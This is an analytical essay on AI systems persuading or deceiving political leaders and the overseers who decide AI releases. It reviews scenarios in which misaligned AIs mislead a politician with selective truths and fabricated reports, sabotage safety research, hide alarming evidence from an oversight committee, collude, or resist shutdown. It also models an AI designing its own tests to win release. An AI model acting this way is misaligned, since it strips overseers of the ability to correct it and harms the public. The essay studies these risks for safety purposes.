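# AI persuasion of political leaders and of the people who decide whether to release an AI

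## The two scenarios and the terms they need

AI persuasion is the use of conversation or text by an artificial intelligence (AI) system to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns the general public, such as voters, customers and people who chat with an assistant at home. A smaller literature concerns two groups whose individual decisions bind everyone else: decision-makers and overseers. Decision-makers hold political authority, and include heads of government, ministers, legislators and military commanders. Overseers can restrict, approve, deploy, alter or retire an AI system, and may work for the company that built it or for a government. An AI that persuaded someone in either group to make a bad decision could cause harm without breaking into a computer or controlling a weapon, because that person already has the authority to act.

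Suppose a minister has used an AI assistant for a year to summarise papers and draft replies, and its advice has usually been good. One of her aides keeps warning her against a plan to automate the country's air-defence alerts. Over a month, the assistant's summaries emphasise the aide's absences and mistakes and leave out his successes. She dismisses him, and the plan goes ahead. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is based on a similar story about a politician and a longtime adviser. A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers or users intend.

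The second scenario takes place inside an AI company. A new model is allowed to write programs, but a person must approve each one before it runs, and the model has no internet connection. A safety team has to decide whether to lift these limits. The model helped design the tests, explains one worrying result as a measurement fault, and has a good answer to every question. The team lifts the limits, but the worrying result was real. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who operate it.

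### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This separates it from coercion, which works through an "irresistible" incentive such as a threat of violence. The distinction is a little unclear because the paper also lists threats among the manipulative strategies, and blackmail of an overseer would be a borderline case.

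Rational persuasion gives a person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. It bypasses reason when the person never notices the influence, and counters reason when fear or desire overrides a judgment the person consciously holds. Deception is manipulation that intentionally causes a false belief. Not all manipulation is deception, since someone can play on a minister's fear of looking weak without telling her anything false.

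"On purpose" is an awkward phrase to apply to a machine. El-Sayed and colleagues mostly avoid the phrase by defining a manipulative output by its likely effect on the listener. For deception, they borrow a definition in which false beliefs arise systematically "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". Under that definition, random errors make a model unreliable but not deceptive. It is deceptive if it misinforms people whenever doing so helps bring about some result, whether or not it intends to.

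Definitions of persuasion vary. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) make a similar distinction but put more weight on whether the person is aware of the influence. A wider sense of persuasion, which includes manipulation, is more useful for the two scenarios because honest argument can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy whatever follows, from outcome harm, the damage that results from the changed belief or action. In their example of outcome harm without manipulation, someone is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal and has no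 way of knowing about the child's allergy. A safety team is in the same position when it hears sound arguments based on incomplete tests.

The definitions are hard to apply when a message misleads but every sentence in it is true. The minister's briefing might state that her aide missed six meetings in March, that two confidential drafts reached the press, and that he had access to both, but omit that he spent March in hospital and that forty other people had access to the drafts. Each statement is a relevant fact, as in rational persuasion, but together they misrepresent the aide and leave the minister with a false belief. This is deception if that was the purpose of the selection. Yet El-Sayed and colleagues' ranking of mechanisms by risk of harm puts cherry-picking at an intermediate level, below deception and alongside framing and default options.

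The honesty standards that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models fit this case better because they split honesty into parts. Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* quotes seven of them. The briefing would pass "truthful", which covers only what the model asserts. It would fail "non-deceptive", which rules out attempts to create false impressions, and "forthright", under which the model should volunteer information the user would want. Briefings and barristers' closing speeches are both selective, but a court hears both sides and knows that the barrister speaks for one of them, whereas the minister takes the briefing for a fair summary.

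Selective truth is also hard to measure. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to steer people towards wrong answers, and judges agreed less about which statements were true but misleading than about any other category. Such statements appeared in 37 per cent of the AI's conversations and 25 per cent of the human persuaders'; false statements appeared in 51 and 49 per cent. Conversations with misleading statements had about 1.6 times the odds of success, after allowing for the other features the researchers tagged. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, which might suggest that a briefing that misleads using only true statements is rare. That inference is weak for a minister's office, where staff can check facts and a persuader has more reason to keep each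 sentence true.

Some studies leave the problem out by design. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which examines how AI agents influence one another, does not count omitting or selectively quoting true facts as false assertion. Agents can therefore score low on that measure and still mislead a good deal.

### Who wants the harmful result

The minister's assistant might be acting in its own interest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that self-preservation helps with almost any goal, so an AI could come to resist shutdown or replacement even if it was trained for something else. Such an AI would have reason to influence the people who could stop it and to hide its goals from them.

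Alternatively, a person might be directing the AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI company executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's newest system and uses it to generate persuasive content, exploit psychological weaknesses and gather power. A foreign intelligence service could target a minister in a similar way. In these cases the AI does what its user asks, so making it more obedient would make matters worse. Protection has to come from the system's refusals or from limits on who may use it.

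An AI can also have a secret loyalty, meaning that someone has tampered with its training so that it serves them while appearing to serve its ordinary users. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes this from two cruder kinds of tampering: poisoning the training data to give the AI a general political slant, and installing a backdoor, so that a trigger phrase sets off malicious behaviour. A secretly loyal assistant would need no instruction at the time, so an investigator who read the minister's whole chat history might not find one. Repair is also hard, because developers train leading models on trillions of tokens (fragments of text), and the paper notes that even a political slant is difficult to trace to particular examples.

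The dismissal of the aide would look the same in all three cases. The same is true of a fourth case with no hostile aim, where the assistant made an ordinary mistake or echoed the minister's irritation. This fourth case can do just as much damage, but it calls for a more reliable assistant.

### What "release" can mean

Release is any decision that gives an AI system more freedom or reach, and many of these decisions are made long before a public launch. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, distinguish between a system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world, and its permissions, which are its authorisations to use them. For example, an internet connection is an affordance, and being allowed to send email without asking anyone is a permission. They warn that future systems could manipulate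 poorly informed users into granting more of either.

Next, the company usually uses the model internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release, and that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Selected outsiders may then get access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, lists governments, independent evaluators, security researchers and industry.

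Public deployment can be partial and reversible. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic opened its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June 2026 but limited Claude Mythos, the version without safeguards, to trusted organisations. Three days later the US government barred non-citizens from using either model because of the models' cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions. Lifting them was also a release decision, and the overseers who made it were officials. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that, under a presidential order of the same month, the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models".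 The two scenarios nearly merge here, because one senior official is both decision-maker and overseer.

Cancelling a model's retirement also belongs on the list. If a company plans to withdraw or retrain a model and then decides not to, the model stays in use for longer even though the company has released nothing new.

### The argument in five premises

The case for danger has the same structure in both scenarios:

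1. The AI reaches the person, directly or through what the person reads and hears from others.
2. It can move that person, on that question, far enough to change the decision.
3. The AI, or whoever uses it or holds its loyalty, wants a harmful result.
4. The one decision has large or irreversible effects.
5. Nobody corrects the error in time.

Sceptics can reject the argument at any step. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the case made by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who expects each person to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any attacker, which would stop persuasive messages as a spam filter stops junk mail. That would defeat the first premise, or supply the correction that is missing according to the fifth. Such a defence does little for the minister, because the minister's own assistant is the persuader. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* gives a reason to doubt the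 second premise. Human beings evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, so a short talk with someone they distrust should seldom change what they do about something important. The same essay describes an exception, in which an assistant is so dependable on matters its user can check that the user relies on it for the rest and lets it filter the news.

Stix and colleagues offer two scales for the fourth premise. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The minister can rehire her aide, but nobody can recall a launched missile or a model whose files thousands of people have downloaded. Persistence also matters for the fifth premise because it determines how long a correction can take and still be useful.

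All five steps must hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, all five would hold about 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the figure would be 59 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, but two people who differ moderately on every step will differ greatly on the conclusion. The numbers also apply to a single attempt. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since copies of one model may advise many offices and share the same fault.

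### One powerful person and millions of voters

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a single definition of harmful manipulation, which covers manipulation of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" (quoted in EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment*, 2025). Manipulating a large population is quite a different task from manipulating a high-stakes decision-maker.

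Simon describes a British study in which conversations with AI moved people's political attitudes by an average of about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. That average could mean that everybody moved 10 points, or that one person in ten moved from one end of the scale to the other and the rest didn't move at all. A party might be content with either, because campaigns are concerned with average effects. The difference matters a great deal to someone trying to persuade a single minister, but the average doesn't show which pattern occurred.

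The other major difference is attention. Simon thinks getting people to listen is harder than persuading them once they do. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, so AI lowers the cost but not dramatically. A minister who consults an AI assistant every morning, however, is already listening to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also argues that in a strict hierarchy it is enough to influence the leaders, because they direct everyone below them.

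Powerful people do have protections that voters lack, such as staff, rivals with an interest in exposing a mistake, and procedures that require other people's signatures. Failure is also worse for the persuader. A campaign that fails with one voter can move on to the next, but an assistant that the minister catches slandering her aide may never get another chance to persuade her. The same paper acknowledges that trying to persuade someone can reveal part of the plan, and suggests that an AI might lower this risk by building trust first and then only nudging a person who is already torn between two options.

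### Which evidence bears on which premise

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reaches the person | Recorded cases of leaders and officials who consult chatbots; accounts of who works with a model before release | Use for drafting speeches says little about use for grave decisions |
| It can move the person | Randomized experiments on the public, on officials and on people who check AI work; a formal model of an adviser; the AI-box game, a role-play in which a person playing a confined AI asks a gatekeeper to let it out | Participants rarely have a minister's stakes, staff or time |
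| It, or its user, wants a harmful result | Tests that give a model the chance to press someone; incidents in real use | Behaviour in a staged test may not carry over to real use |
| The decision has large effects | Written scenarios; laws and company rules on who decides | A scenario traces consequences and gives no frequency |
| Nobody corrects the error | Experiments on people who check AI work; release and policy procedures | Rules on paper may fail under time pressure |

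The second premise has by far the most experimental evidence, including *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to treat that evidence as support for the third premise too. The study tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model's propensity, measured as how often it used manipulative techniques, did not consistently predict how much participants' beliefs and behaviour changed.

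The design also limits what can be concluded from the propensity figures. In one condition the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In the other they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, but otherwise left the methods open. The researchers supplied the goal in both conditions, so the results show what a model will do for a user with an agenda, not whether it would develop such an agenda itself. The comparison group read cards that the researchers had chosen to favour one side, so the measured effects are what the AI added to a one-sided briefing.

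## Written scenarios of a misled political leader, and the objections

The story of the minister and her aide is a short version of one in Cody Rushing's January 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. In the essay, a busy politician's AI assistant is trying to make her believe, falsely, that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Rushing imagines an AI that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely and makes AI research a hundred times faster. The essay also assumes that the AI is trying hard to plant specific false beliefs, perhaps because a foreign state poisoned its training or because it seeks power. It further assumes that different models collude and that nobody has put safeguards in place. Given these assumptions, the story is about how the AI reaches the politician, how it persuades her, and why nobody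 corrects the error.

### How the assistant misleads the politician

The assistant first raises concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the politician dismisses them. The concerns turn out to be right. Her state spends $40 million on emergency repairs, her approval rating collapses, and the assistant works for hours to help her recover. She learns to listen when it disagrees with her. Up to this point, an honest assistant and a patient dishonest one could have given identical advice, so she can't tell from its record which one she has.

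It also controls much of what she reads, because it summarises documents and decides what deserves her attention. When she asks for evidence against the claim about her adviser, it gives her the weakest counterarguments.

Over a month, other sources seem to confirm the claim. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work for a week and has left a lot of his work to his own AI. A think-tank report fabricated by an AI has persuasive graphs that appear to show his foreign-policy advice was consistently poor. Her inbox fills with emails demanding action on the very issue he had told her to ignore. Some are from real constituents and some are synthetic, and algorithms amplify all of them.

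By the end, six other sources support the claim, and all of them trace back in some way to the same AI. Suppose the politician starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that her adviser is disloyal, and each of the six reports is three times as likely to reach her if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. How much the reports should change her estimate depends on how they were produced, which she cannot tell from her position. If they are independent, her estimate should rise to about 97 per cent. If all six repeat a single original report, it should rise to only about 14 per cent. If the assistant would have produced them whether he was loyal or not, it should stay at 5 per cent.

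The assistant makes a single false claim, openly and in its usual helpful tone, and needs very little eloquence to do it. Rushing lists what shapes people's beliefs: how useful a source has been, what colleagues and authorities think, how often a claim comes up, whether it serves the listener's interests or fits her identity, what evidence she sees, and how hard she looks for the truth. Skill in argument helps with a few of these, but a trusted assistant that controls information has an advantage on all of them except the last. Rushing expects most officials to do little checking, partly because a politician who double-checks everything works more slowly than rivals who don't. The leader's trust is also reasonable, because if 999 of the assistant's 1,000 surprising claims are true, believing it serves her well every time but once.

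Rushing concludes that an AI of this kind could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a trusted colleague, but not to believe that one plus one is three. Even so, the story requires the AI to work unnoticed in other organisations too, so that it can fabricate the think-tank report and write the emails. An assistant confined to the politician's own office would have far fewer ways to support its lie.

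### Two larger scenarios

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival. It covers both overseers and political leaders. An older model, Agent-3, finds that copies of a newer one, Agent-4, do better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, almost as if Agent-4 had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. After learning of this and other signs, the company's safety researchers warn that Agent-4 may be misaligned. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it, and in the darker of the scenario's two endings, they vote 6–4 to continue.

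AI persuasion has little to do with that vote, in which two members could have stopped the model by voting differently. Human researchers and executives tell the members that the evidence is inconclusive and that the Chinese rival is only two months behind.

Agent-4 later designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. Agent-5 can read the company's emails and internal messages, so it knows what evidence would alarm the committee and what would reassure it. It makes sure that the alarming evidence never appears and that the reassuring evidence arrives quickly and is well presented. This isn't very difficult, because the committee had already decided that things were probably fine. Soon powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. It slants its advice and trades favours between politicians. In 2028 it convinces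 the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing, so each country's build-up helps to confirm the other's fears.

*AI 2027* does not claim that a superintelligence could convince any human of anything. It says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Alex Kastner, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes a similar point about another story, in which Agent-5 helps a company's chief executive rise to political power. Kastner tentatively thinks Agent-5 would have a good chance of succeeding with the political skill of the best humans, if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could influence them all in a coordinated way. No lobbyist has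 ever had those two advantages. In both stories, the AI needs less skill because it has extraordinary access.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, the leader may be the one doing harm. A head of state has exclusive access to AI advisers that surpass the best human experts. He asks them how to get AI systems that are loyal only to him into the military, and whether the systems already there are loyal enough to support a coup. Good advice makes him dangerous, so the advisers don't need to mislead him. Forethought warns that AI systems with a secret loyalty could instead mislead his opponents by giving them bad advice on technical and strategic questions.

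In one of the report's short scenarios, an army relies on AI for strategic advice. Several companies supply it, but one system is better than the rest, so most personnel use that one. A group of officers hacks it and uses it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. Officers who would have resisted alongside others now believe they would be alone. If enough of them give up as a result, the coup gains the support that the message falsely reported. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The army in the scenario already had several, which suggests that officers would also need to compare the systems' answers.

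### What a written scenario can establish

A scenario can help answer people who think there is no path to disaster by describing one in which each step could follow from the one before. Writing a scenario also forces the author to fill in steps that a general argument can skip, and it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* that the scenario contradicts itself. In it, the leading AI becomes almost godlike and medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029, yet everyone else's defences hardly improve. Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that there was no contradiction, because by then misaligned AIs would be developing nearly all of the new technology. He asked Buterin to write a rival scenario, and predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who could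 build his proposed defences in time.

A scenario can't show how likely its path is. Every added detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable. A politician could be misled about an adviser in thousands of ways, and the version with the $40 million repair bill is only one of them. *AI 2027* says its team is not particularly attached to the scenario and explored many other branches while writing it. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, has since added that the team didn't expect events to move quite that fast.

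Rushing makes one observation that might seem to bear on likelihood, based on running tabletop exercises in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles. The *AI 2027* team designed the format. At one point the players have to decide how persuasive the AIs are, and Rushing thinks most of them underestimate it.

This is weak evidence, because no AI of the kind in the exercise exists and nobody knows the right answer. "Underestimate" can only mean that the players guessed lower than Rushing did, which could also happen if the players were sensible and the facilitator expected too much. Rushing doesn't report how many people played, what they guessed or whether they changed their minds afterwards. The exercises do suggest that the idea of a highly persuasive AI isn't obvious, even to people who agreed to spend hours imagining powerful AI. If real officials share the players' intuitions,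 they may not prepare for it.

### Biased human advisers

The politician in the essay is surrounded by AI, which governments might not allow. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, which gives institutions many chances to limit the harm. Rushing replies that governments are already adopting AI quickly, and cites the Pentagon's plans to put leading models on all its networks. But a government can give every official a chatbot and still keep people in charge of sorting a minister's post and choosing her briefings.

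A different objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that human technical advisers are often misaligned too: they exaggerate threats from their own field or have political biases. The commenter says that politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much or too little, but that this hasn't destroyed democracies. The commenter expects AI advisers to cause similar problems, unless issues become too complicated for leaders to follow even with help from advisers who argue against each other.

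Rushing answers that human advisers have been tolerable because an adviser could rarely influence many other decision-makers, and because leaders still did most of the important thinking themselves, including asking what an adviser stood to gain. An AI could be both adviser and executive assistant, and would summarise the documents that a leader might use to check its advice.

Human advisers also have different biases, which partly cancel out, and they compete to influence the leader. If many offices use copies of one model, the chief of staff who might have objected could be getting her advice from that same model.

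The commenter also asked what catastrophe AI persuasion could cause that human advisers would not have caused anyway. Rushing has no single example, but replies that many decisions might each be survivable but catastrophic together, and that dismissing the right adviser could be one of them. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the essay explains how the politician comes to dismiss her adviser in much more detail than why the dismissal matters.

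By the end of the exchange, the commenter accepts that leaders would be tempted to defer to a sufficiently capable AI on every question of strategy, but thinks "persuasion" is the wrong name for this. Rushing concedes that the AI's persuasive ability may not need to be very good. If persuasion is defined broadly, much of the disagreement is about words, but it still matters for testing. If the problem is deference, a model could score poorly on a test of persuasive skill and still be dangerous as a minister's adviser.

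### Rival AIs

Leaders could ask a second AI to check the first. Buterin thinks anyone facing a superintelligent persuader should have a slightly less capable AI to help them analyse its messages. Giving everyone such an AI would take a long time. But if a few decisions matter most, it may be enough to give one to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make them, and he says many such people are already comfortable consulting several AIs. He also wants people to get their information from more varied sources, so that no single system can shape all of it.

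Kokotajlo objects that no suitable second AI would exist in his scenario. OpenBrain has no American rival that is both close behind and trustworthy. The Chinese company has a capable model, but that model is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leading one and at least one of them had an aligned model.

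In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden argues that several misaligned AIs would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Tom Davidson asks why they would side with each other rather than with people. He argues that a single defector could expose the rest, and that humans can back their promises with legal institutions, whereas an AI planning to seize power is already breaking its promises. Finnveden doubts that people would offer the AIs enough to make defection worthwhile. He also thinks that once AIs are capable enough, people couldn't judge which one was telling the truth.

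If the politician's second AI were willing to expose the lie, it could do so if it had the adviser's attendance records and could trace the think-tank's data. It would be of little use if it saw only the first AI's summaries. Rushing also doubts that an open disagreement would always help. The politician might conclude that AIs often disagree and ignore the dispute, distrust both AIs, or switch her loyalty to the second one. The essay suggests that good procedures for handling such disputes could help, and mentions research on AI debate, in which models argue opposing sides in front of a judge.

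A second AI is therefore a much better defence against one compromised model than against a general failure to make AIs trustworthy. If a foreign state has tampered with one company's model, there is no obvious reason to expect a competitor's model to support the lie.

### A ceiling on persuasive skill

Some sceptics doubt that persuasion far beyond the human level is possible. Persuasion depends on mood, timing and circumstance, and the target can push back, whereas chess has fixed rules, quick feedback and little luck, which lets better players keep winning by wider margins. Successful salespeople seem to owe much of their success to finding the right customers and making many attempts, and hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. Influencing others has also long been useful to humans, so evolution may have brought us closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics.

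*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) notes that influential theories of communication propose hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, but it still predicts that conversational AI will become more persuasive in the near future.

People who find these scenarios plausible reply that some humans are exceptionally persuasive. Any one cult leader or politician fails with most people, but many people are susceptible to someone. An AI that could adapt its approach to each listener would, they argue, persuade more people than any one human could, even if it never did better with a listener than the human best suited to persuade them. It could also give each person the private attention that a politician can give to only a few.

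Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their work, counts their predictions about persuasion and forecasting as already falsified or soon to be. Experiments have since found that AI is more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation, which is evidence against a ceiling at the level of human experts. Getting people to act against their own interest is a stricter test than changing their opinions, but the misled politician would not see herself as acting against her interest, because she believes that getting rid of a disloyal adviser serves it.

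*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* identifies limits on AI persuasion that come more from circumstances than from skill. Security checks can keep an AI off channels it might use to reach people. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, although labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. The people in the study didn't know their persuaders, so AI's advantage may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. That should help the adviser if he gets to speak to the politician in person, although after a year of daily use the assistant isn't a stranger to the politician either.

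A low ceiling on persuasive skill would be reassuring about an AI that has to win over a suspicious person in one conversation. It would do much less to rule out *AI 2027*, where lobbyist-level skill is enough, or Rushing's story, where most of what makes the deception succeed happens before the assistant makes its false claim.

### Whether the truth comes out

The adviser in the story knows he is loyal and has every reason to say so, but Rushing doubts that this would save him. Tobacco executives continued to maintain that smoking was safe despite efforts to correct them. A correction may never reach the politician, particularly if an AI decides what she sees. If it does, she may treat it as one argument against many. Rushing imagines someone about to lose his job protesting in the politician's office, and expects her to hear him out and carry on as before.

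The tobacco example is less discouraging than it looks, because the executives had a lot of money at stake in their belief, while the politician gains nothing from losing a good adviser. And people did come to accept the truth about smoking, though it took decades.

An AI that wanted to mislead a government would also do better to choose lies that few people can check. The claim about the adviser is easier to check because he works down the corridor, can produce his own records and has colleagues who will vouch for him. When Agent-5 warns the military about secret Chinese weapons, very few people can check, and most of them may be relying on Agent-5 for their intelligence.

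Some of Rushing's proposed safeguards are meant to make lies easier to catch. One is to avoid large shared memory banks across government, which would make it harder for copies of the same AI to coordinate. The chief of staff's copy might then describe the adviser quite differently from the politician's copy, and the chief of staff and the politician could notice the difference when they next spoke.

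## A mathematical model of an adviser who steers a decision

Rushing's assistant has to tell the politician something false, but an adviser can also steer a decision while reporting every result truthfully, by choosing which tests to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much influence this gives. In their theory, the adviser can gain even though the decision-maker knows that the adviser chose the tests to influence her and perfectly applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

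### A release decision with numbers

Their example is a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, but the same numbers work for a release. Suppose a safety team thinks there is a 0.3 probability that an AI is safe, and will release it if that probability reaches 0.5. The "sender", who designs the testing, wants a release whether or not the AI is safe. The sender could be a manager who is keen to launch, or the AI itself if it helps to design its own tests. Events happen in this order:

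1. The sender chooses a test and tells the team how often safe and unsafe AIs pass it.
2. The sender runs the test and reports the result truthfully.
3. The team updates its estimate and decides.

Without a test, the team never releases, because the probability that the AI is safe is 0.3 and the team requires at least 0.5. With a perfect test, it releases 30 per cent of the time. The sender does best with a flawed test that every safe AI passes and that 3/7 of unsafe AIs also pass. Out of 100 AIs, all 30 safe ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. An AI that passes therefore has a probability of exactly 0.5 of being safe, so the team releases all 60, including the 30 unsafe ones.

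The sender can't do better than this. If 31 unsafe AIs passed, a pass would leave the probability that the AI is safe just under 0.5, and the team would release nothing. Bayes' rule also keeps the team's average belief at its starting value of 0.3. The belief ends at 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and at zero in the other 40 per cent. The sender controls only how beliefs are spread around that average, and arranges for as many cases as possible to reach the 0.5 threshold.

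In general, if the starting probability is *p* and the threshold is a higher number *t*, the sender can get a release *p*/*t* of the time, and a fraction 1 − *t* of those releases will be unsafe.

| Threshold for release | Unsafe AIs that pass the sender's best test | Released | Released and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 in 7 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 1 in 7 | 40% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 21 | 33.3% | 3.3% |
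| 1 | none | 30% | 0% |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes the sender supply a better test, which cuts unsafe releases by almost nine-tenths while the team still releases every safe AI. This only works if a better test exists. If one unsafe AI in ten passes even the best test available, a pass raises the probability that the AI is safe to only 0.81, and a team with a threshold of 0.9 will never release anything.

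The bottom row matches a point Kamenica and Gentzkow make in a footnote. If the receiver can also bind herself in advance, she can promise to choose the sender's least favourite option unless the evidence settles the question, which forces the sender to reveal everything. The promise is hard to keep, because a team that has just seen a fairly good result will be tempted to release the AI after all. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that part of the sender's advantage comes from making the first proposal, and reports supporting simulations with two AI reasoning models.

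The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense if releasing an unsafe AI is exactly as bad as holding back a safe one, and 0.9 makes sense if it is nine times as bad. Either way, the sender's best test leaves the team no better off than having no test. At 0.5, for every 100 AIs, the team holds back 30 safe ones without the test and releases 30 unsafe ones with it, which is equally bad.

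A rational team is also no worse off by its own standards. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms the people it targets, they may not be fully rational. But the public can lose even when the team doesn't. If an unsafe release is nine times as bad for everyone else as holding back a safe AI, and the team keeps its threshold at 0.5, those 30 unsafe releases do nine times as much damage as holding back 30 safe AIs would.

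### Whether the sender can commit

The result depends on the sender choosing the test openly and reporting whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with cases where outside rules enforce it. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals only consider clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. The result also holds when the sender may hide what the test finds, as long as the receiver knows which test the sender chose and can verify whatever the sender reports. Hiding a finding gains the sender nothing, because the team would treat silence as a fail.

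Without commitment, the sender loses its influence. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) shows that if the prosecutor can say anything he likes, the judge ignores him and always acquits. Similarly, if the safety team released every AI that the sender called safe, the sender would call every AI safe, and its reports would carry no information. The team therefore ignores the reports and releases no AIs, instead of 60 per cent of them. A rational team should not be influenced at all by an AI that can only assert its own safety.

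Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. It can still be useful when the sender and receiver want nearly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the sender then reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

For example, suppose a team can give an AI any amount of freedom from 0 to 1 and wants to match this to the AI's reliability, which only the AI knows. Every level of reliability is equally likely, and the AI always wants 0.12 more freedom than it should have. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with these numbers, the AI can credibly reveal only whether its reliability is above or below 0.26. The team grants the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.63 if the AI says "above" and 0.13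 if it says "below". An AI at exactly 0.26 would like 0.38, which is halfway between the two grants, so it is indifferent between them. An AI above that point prefers the larger grant and an AI below it prefers the smaller one, so neither gains by lying. If the AI wanted only 0.01 too much, it could credibly distinguish seven ranges. If it wanted 0.25 too much or more, it could credibly reveal nothing.

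A sender who always wants the same outcome can sometimes be credible too, if there are more than two options. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) gives an example in which a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank prefers the second reform to the first, and either reform to the status quo. The lawmaker will adopt a reform only if it is at least 75 per cent likely to be the good one.

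The think tank always recommends the second reform when it is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad. That recommendation leaves the lawmaker exactly 75 per cent sure that the reform is good, and he follows it half the time. When the think tank recommends the first reform, he always agrees. The think tank values a half chance of the second reform, its favourite, as much as the certainty of the first, so it has no reason to lie. The lawmaker adopts one of the two reforms two-thirds of the time. Similarly, an assistant that wanted a minister to approve a large defence programme could gain credibility by sometimes recommending a smaller one.

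Real advisers usually fall between full commitment and cheap talk, because lying can have consequences for them. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can't do better with any other form of communication than with full commitment. The 60 per cent figure is therefore an upper limit, provided the team is rational and starts from the right probability.

### A second source, and a wrong starting point

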